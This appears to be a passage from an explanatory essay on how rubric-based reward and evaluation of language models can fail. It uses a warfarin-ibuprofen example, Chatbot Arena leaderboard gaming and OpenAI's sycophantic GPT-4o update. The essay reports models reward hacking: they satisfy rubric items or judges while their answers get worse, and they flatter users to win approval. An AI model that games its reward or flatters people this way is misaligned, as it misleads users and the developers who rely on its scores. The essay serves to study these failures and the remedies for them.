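The test conversations were new to the model, but the doctors' rubrics for training and testing came from the same project. If those doctors rarely thought of a certain kind of danger, both sets of rubrics would leave it out. GPT-4o mini also supplied the training rewards and graded the finished models, so any answers it overrated could have raised both the rewards and the test scores.

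The results for the researchers' science models are more independent evidence, because these models were tested on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test whose answer key doesn't share the gaps in a rubric or the biases of a judge. Training with rubrics improved accuracy by up to 7% compared with training on a judge's mark alone. On HealthBench, the largest gain over the same baseline was 31%, but the two tests cover different subjects, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

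Gunjal and colleagues also tested model judges on medical answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, pairing each answer that practitioners had approved with an altered version. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often when they had a rubric. This is good evidence that rubrics help judges apply the listed criteria, but it doesn't show that those criteria are complete.

Models may be especially poor at listing pitfalls. When the researchers removed the pitfalls from model-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest the pitfalls were too vague to be useful, because predicting a model's most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. The missing warning about warfarin is the kind of pitfall a rubric should include.

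### When scores rise and answers get worse

In the warfarin example, training reduced the number of warnings, although nobody had rewarded leaving them out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar effect in real training on medical consultations. The trained model's coverage score rose by 5 points, but its appropriateness score fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. This happened with both model sizes and in every training run.

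The score that researchers usually publish went up, and the damage appeared only on criteria kept out of training. Two model judges also compared the answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in nearly all of them. Doctors might have judged the size of the loss differently, but the wording of the held-out criteria alone is unlikely to explain it.

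A careless judge could cause such a result by giving undeserved credit, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested strong judges. The trained model still beat the original model when these judges applied the rubric, but it lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without the rubric. It had learned to include the points in the rubric while its answers became less precise, less relevant or more long-winded. Stricter checking during training reduced the preference for the original model but didn't remove it.

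Quality can also fall on criteria that the rubric includes. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that the scores on some dimensions fell consistently as the total rose. A developer can detect this kind of loss by checking the separate scores, but a criterion missing from the rubric has no score to check.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Xia and colleagues compare answers on each dimension separately, so that a gain in one can't so easily offset a loss in another. They also use overall preferences to find dimensions that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for exactly the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for faults and repairs them before training begins. Leaving out criteria at random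 wouldn't help the warfarin user, because none of the five items contains the warning. An overall preference might help, if the person or model giving it knows about the interaction.

### When the judge is the same model

Reusing a judge can hide mistakes in how it applies the criteria. For example, a judge might accept "see a doctor if you're worried" as an explanation of when to have an ankle examined. Training would then make that sentence more common, and the same judge would accept it again in the evaluation.

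To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* graded the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It also counted how often the training judge marked a criterion as met when the stronger judge did not. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers.

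*Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Gemini model was the judge in both training and evaluation. On 81 prompts, the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. When GPT-5.4-mini was the evaluator instead, the number rose only from 25 to 26. But the researchers generated new answers for the second judge, so the gap may partly reflect different answers rather than different judges. With only 81 prompts, chance could also plausibly explain it.

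*RuACT* (2026) uses a better design, in which different judges grade the same saved answers. One Qwen model supplies the training judgements, a DeepSeek model does the main evaluation and a newer Qwen model provides a second check. The DeepSeek model is the more independent evaluator, since related models may make the same mistakes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, a judge from the same family as the training judge also rated the answers as worse than before, but by a smaller margin.

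Changing the judge can't make up for a missing criterion. Any accurate judge would give the ibuprofen answer 5 out of 5.

### When one expert writes the answer and the rubric

On the first Mercor project that Dzieza describes, the same person wrote the question, the ideal answer and the criteria. An expert who overlooked the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen might recommend ibuprofen in the ideal answer and then write a criterion that awards a point for naming it. A reviewer who compared the answer with the criteria would find that they matched. If the developer used the answer as a demonstration and the criteria for both reward and evaluation, all three would contain the same mistake.

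Errors can spread in the same way when a model derives the rubric from someone else's text. In the bicarbonate example, an essential criterion requires a dose of about 150 milliequivalents, so if the reference answer's dose were wrong, training would reward the wrong dose. Another of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts is about how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The rubric repeats the misspelling in a criterion that requires an explanation of the effect of immulcifiers, so an answer that only pointed out that the word doesn't exist would fail that criterion.

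There are still good reasons to base a rubric on an ideal answer. The expert who wrote the answer knows which parts matter most, and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, access to reference answers raised the trained model's score from 32.0% to 35.9%. Basing the rubric on the answer is more of a problem in evaluation, where the developer needs to find out what the expert overlooked.

Discussion between experts can catch some omissions. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes how Mercor's experts consult others in their field before settling on a rubric. A colleague who has treated a bleeding patient on warfarin would probably ask for a warning. But people with similar backgrounds may leave out the same things. When Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes, it found that people disagree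 about what is funny. Its chief executive told CNN that the company needed experts who understood humour in different places.

Working conditions may also affect what a rubric contains. One retail expert told Dzieza that the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, which leaves less time to think of rare problems. On some projects, developers want rubrics only for tasks that current models fail. A rubric for such a task may concentrate on what the model gets wrong and omit what it already does well, so that the model isn't rewarded for keeping those strengths.

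### Training for a public vote

Public voting sites use their visitors' preferences as criteria instead of a written rubric. Developers can obtain prompts and votes from Chatbot Arena, use them to improve a model and then have the site's visitors rank it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models. It estimates that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

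New prompts don't fully protect such a test, because visitors repeat one another. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word, or 9% counting near-copies. Developers can also learn from the data which subjects visitors like. One published sample of 33,000 conversations, for example, contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

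In the paper's experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on Arena prompts, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objects that the experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model instead of human voters. This is correct, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen in the public ranking. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results correlated 98.6% with the site's rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on data that resembles the test.

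Developers can also fit a model to the vote by choosing which version to release. The paper found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, just by luck.

Arena replies that any developer may test several versions if capacity allows, and that new votes soon remove the part of the score that was due to luck. It estimates that this part is about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52% against an equally good model. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until visitors had cast another 2,000 votes after the release.

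New votes correct for luck, but they come from visitors with the same tastes. If a developer chose the most cheerful version because visitors liked its tone, later visitors would probably like it too. Arena says any sizeable gain must come from a substantially better model, which is true only if "better" means what its visitors prefer. In response to Arena's first statement, Willison, a software developer and blogger, argued that letting companies test many versions and publish only the winner encourages them to game the ranking. He also pointed out that the unpublished scores would help people understand how well those companies build models.

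Arena also disputes the paper's figures on access, saying that open models account for 40.9% of the site's data, not 8.8%. But the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with open parameters gives 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

### What OpenAI measured before the GPT-4o update

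In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's reward. It was already using the same kind of rating, collected in trials with small groups of users, to decide whether to release new models. OpenAI says these trials also track preferences between two answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would therefore tend to do well in the trials.

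OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust its good test results over the expert testers' doubts.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to encouragement today may regret acting on it next month, but neither the reward nor the trial would record that regret. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

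OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It can now block a release because of testers' comments, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The new tests should catch sycophancy, and expert testers may still notice problems that nobody has thought to test for.

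### Sharing a goal without sharing the test

An evaluation has to share the goal of training, or its results will be irrelevant, as they would be if a medical assistant were tested on chess. A mismatch can also make results confusing. InstructGPT's labelling priorities were reversed between training and evaluation, so a low score could have meant that the model had learned exactly what its training labels rewarded.

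This is a good argument for sharing the goal, but two tests with the same goal can still differ in their items, wording and judges. For the user on warfarin, the goal is safe and useful advice about pain.

| What training and evaluation share | What the evaluation can miss | A change that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin | Another doctor writes a list without seeing the first |
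| Wording | A stock phrase that technically meets an item | Reword the item to ask whether the user would know what to do |
| Judge | An answer that the judge wrongly accepts | Use a judge from another model family, or a person |
| Goal | Advice that is safe but not what patients need | Ask patients what they want from the assistant |

A second list of criteria doesn't help much if the developer looks only at the total. Suppose the new list contains the original five items and a sixth, a warning about ibuprofen. Answer A misses only the warning and answer B misses only the dose, so both score 5 out of 6. The model's average would be 83% both before and after training, even though the share of answers with the warning had fallen from 50% to 12%. The developer would see the fall only by looking at the sixth item separately or by giving it more weight than the dose.

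Evaluators can also compare complete answers without a fixed list of criteria, as the professionals did for GDPval. They can then count any fault they notice, including faults that nobody thought to list. But confident wording or layout may also sway them, and a precise list helps to prevent this. If a model scores better on the list but loses in the open comparison, the developer has to read the answers to find out whether the list is missing a criterion or the evaluators preferred the old style.
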